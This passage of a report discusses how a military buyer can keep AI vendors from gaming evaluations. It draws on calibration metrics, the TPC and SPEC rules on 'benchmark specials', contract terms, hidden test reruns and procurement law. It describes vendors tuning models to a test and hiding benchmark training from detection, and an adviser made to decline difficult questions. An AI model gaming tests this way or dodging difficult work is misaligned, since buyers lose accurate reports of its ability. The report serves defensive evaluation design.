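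| Version of the adviser | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first delivered | 78% | 0.070 | 0.1665 | 0.0103 | 0.6135 |
| Confidence reworded to 64%, 71% and 89% | 78% | 0.010 | 0.1614 | 0.0103 | 0.6186 |
| Always says 78% | 78% | 0 | 0.1716 | 0 | 0.6084 |
| Says 78%, plus 50 nonsense answers at 0% | 74.1% | 0 | 0.1630 | 0.0289 | 0.5780 |

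ECE ranks the two least useful versions first. The nonsense version also has the best resolution and a better Brier score than the adviser as first delivered. Of the four measures that use stated confidence, only the one in the last column, the average of the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, ranks the nonsense version last. Their results are the best evidence that a vendor that optimizes for such a score will improve its product.

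The combined score also discourages declining to answer. If the army counts a declined question as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, declining earns nothing, while an honest attempt earns a little on average. The army should still set separate minimums for accuracy, resolution and the share of questions answered, because a single total can hide a weakness in one of them. For bridge limits and other subjects where a wrong answer could kill someone, the army may prefer a rule that rewards declining.

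The differences in the last column are small. The reworded version leads the constant one by 0.0102, with a margin of error of about 0.005 if both answer the same 1,000 questions. A change in difficulty could easily move either score by more than that, so the army should compare bidders on the same questions instead of relying on a fixed passing score.

These calculations take almost no work once the army has the answers and confidence figures. It is harder to explain to a contracting officer, and perhaps to a judge, why an adviser with an ECE of zero failed.

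### Rules against products built for the test

The computer industry has dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. Vendors tune hardware and software to the public tests that customers use to decide what to buy, and two industry bodies have written rules about which kinds of tuning count as cheating.

#### Databases and the TPC

*Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is an insider's account of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). In the mid-1980s, database vendors advertised their systems' speed on loosely defined tests and often dropped requirements that slowed them down. Eight companies founded the TPC in 1988 to set common rules. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, simulated bank transactions and required vendors to publish a full report of how they ran it.

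In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database solely to raise its TPC-A results. Standish said a typical customer wouldn't use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley grants that it had some justification, because the rules did not mention such features. The TPC never decided whether Oracle had cheated.

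That September the TPC prohibited "benchmark specials," features that improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October 1994.

A later version of the rule, in TPC (2010), lists signs of a benchmark special. Judges should ask whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether the vendor discourages customers from using it, and whether any customers use it. They need only a clear preponderance of the evidence, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI buyer could borrow most of these questions. If a vendor switches on a special confidence-adjusting step for benchmark X and advises against using it at headquarters, the army has good reason to exclude the result.

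The TPC also began to require approval from a certified auditor before a company could publish a result. Shanley considers the auditors very effective, though this is the TPC's judgment of its own system. Companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, to run the tests.

#### Processors and SPEC

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes tests of processor speed. The tests are real programs, which a vendor translates from source code into processor instructions using a compiler. A better compiler makes many programs faster, but a compiler can also contain a trick that speeds up only the tests.

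SPEC's rules for its 2026 processor benchmarks are meant to separate general optimizations from "benchmark specials". A technique is a benchmark special if, for example, it activates when it detects the name of a SPEC program, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A vendor can defend a technique by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it. If there is evidence for both sides or for neither, SPEC's committee considers other signs, such as how narrow the conditions are under which the technique applies.

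SPEC requires vendors to use components that customers can obtain, with documentation and the option of support. A rule like this would have excluded the experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena. SPEC's "base" score also requires the same compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. For an AI adviser, the equivalent would be one set of instructions for the whole test instead of a different prompt for each subject.

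SPEC enforced its ban on narrow tuning against results that used an Intel compiler. It later added a note to one of these results, for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023), saying that the compiler improved one program in the suite "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset," through a change with narrow applicability. SPEC said it would no longer publish results that used this optimization, but left the old ones up for historical reference. More than 2,600 results carry this note, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*.

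The xFusion result can be used to estimate how much such a trick raises an overall score. The overall score of 282 is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, and the affected program scored 449. If that program had scored 300 without the trick, the overall score would have been about 271. Making one program 50% faster would therefore have raised the overall score by about 4%, which could decide a close competition.

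The episode is evidence that a rule can work, but slowly. The compiler dated from March 2022, and the note was in place by the end of January 2024. Anyone who bought a server in between because of those scores got no warning. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but it encourages review by other companies, which have a strong incentive to find a rival's tricks.

The 1.75% test would be harder to apply to AI. An investigator can switch off a compiler technique and measure the difference, but can't remove one batch of examples from a finished model. The army could ask the vendor for a copy saved just before the last round of training, then test both that copy and the finished model on benchmark X and a set of officers' questions. If the last round added eight points on X and nothing on the officers' questions, it was probably a benchmark special. The vendor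 could respond by spreading its benchmark training across earlier rounds, so that no single comparison would reveal it.

### Contract terms

Some gaming is a breach only if the contract mentions it. The army could require the vendor to state whether it trained on the named test's questions, answers or close paraphrases. It could also require the vendor to record and disclose every version it ran on the test, including those it discarded.

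This is easy to write and gives insiders something definite to report. The Air Force learned of Northrop's false data from insiders. But a vendor may honestly not know what is in its training data, and a reseller almost certainly won't. The army could ask the vendor to describe how it searched the data, though the filters developers commonly use miss most paraphrases. A vendor could also avoid knowing by buying its training data from a supplier that doesn't check what it contains.

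A second term should tie the score to the product. The simplest way is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The contract should record the fingerprint of the tested version. It should also record the version's instructions, tools and how much computing it used per question, because a vendor can alter the results by changing these without touching the files.

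A fingerprint doesn't help much if the vendor hosts the adviser and updates it every few weeks. The army could instead rerun 200 hidden questions after each update. If accuracy was 78% on the full test, each rerun would have about an 80% chance of revealing a ten-point drop but would usually miss a three-point one. Each rerun would also expose 200 more questions to the vendor.

The strongest check is to grade the adviser's answers to questions officers have actually asked. The vendor doesn't choose these questions and can't know them in advance. The army should draw them at random from the adviser's logs instead of relying on officers to report mistakes. Grading 300 answers at 20 minutes each would take experts 100 hours, and a score of 78% would have a margin of error of about five points.

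This will affect the vendor's behavior only if some of the payment depends on it. Acceptance is usually final, so the contract would have to let the army withhold part of the price until it had graded the sample. The vendor might object that its income would then depend on how well officers phrase their questions. That is a fair complaint, and vendors would probably raise their prices to cover the risk. The vendor could also reduce the risk by making the adviser decline anything difficult, but counting declined questions in the result would deal with that.

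### Fairness to vendors

Vendors have good reasons to prefer published tests. A company that can't see the questions may not know what to build, and can't point out errors in them. That risk is serious, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in one widely used coding test were broken. Secrecy also makes it easier for an official to favor one bidder, and a company that has worked with the agency before may have a good idea of what is in the test.

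Published tests can also lead to better products, because they give engineers more to work on than secret tests do. TPC-A's record rose from 33 transactions a second to 3,692 in about four years. Shanley attributes part of this to vendors getting better at running the benchmark, and part to real improvements in hardware and software, including fixes for performance bugs that the benchmark exposed. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* explains that SPEC lets compiler developers tune for its published programs if a wider class of programs benefits, so scores on the same hardware typically rise as a test ages.

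The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that standard benchmarks would help the Pentagon screen out weak systems and find risky behavior before deployment. A buyer can get much of that benefit from a test whose topics and scoring rules are public, even if the questions are kept private.

US procurement law seems to allow such a test. In a negotiated competition, section 15.304 of the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the solicitation to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance. Under the same section, the agency need not disclose its rating method. Most agencies now work from a rewritten version of the regulation, so a contracting officer should check the wording there before withholding the method. The duty to disclose significant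 factors is also set by statute, so rewriting the regulation can't remove it.

GAO, which decides protests from losing bidders, has generally let agencies consider matters reasonably related to a stated factor, even if the solicitation doesn't list them. It has objected when an agency judged bids on something that bidders could not have expected. By that reasoning, the army could announce that it will score "accuracy and confidence on engineering and logistics questions" and keep the questions secret. A losing bidder would have good grounds to protest, however, if a third of the hidden questions were about maritime law.

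A protest could also expose the questions, because the agency has to produce the relevant records of its evaluation. GAO can issue a protective order that lets only outside lawyers and consultants see the records, which should keep the questions from the vendor's engineers. The army might still prefer to retire any questions that came up in a protest.

These disclosure rules cover the choice of a winner. An acceptance test comes later and depends on what the two sides agreed, so a secret test is safest if the contract describes its subjects, scoring and passing mark and lets the army choose the questions. The rules also differ for prototypes. According to a Defense Innovation Unit solicitation, the unit's "commercial solutions openings," the method it used for MYSTIC DEPOT, rely on a separate authority for prototype agreements. These agreements are largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition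 Regulation, so officials have more freedom to keep a test secret and losing companies have fewer ways to challenge it.

The army can meet many of the vendors' objections by publishing everything except the live questions. Bidders would get the list of subjects, the scoring formula, the instructions the adviser will receive and perhaps 100 sample questions with answers. After each round the army would publish the questions it retired, so vendors could check them for errors and ask for a new score if they found enough. Retired questions soon become training data, so the army would have to pay for replacements for as long as it used the test.
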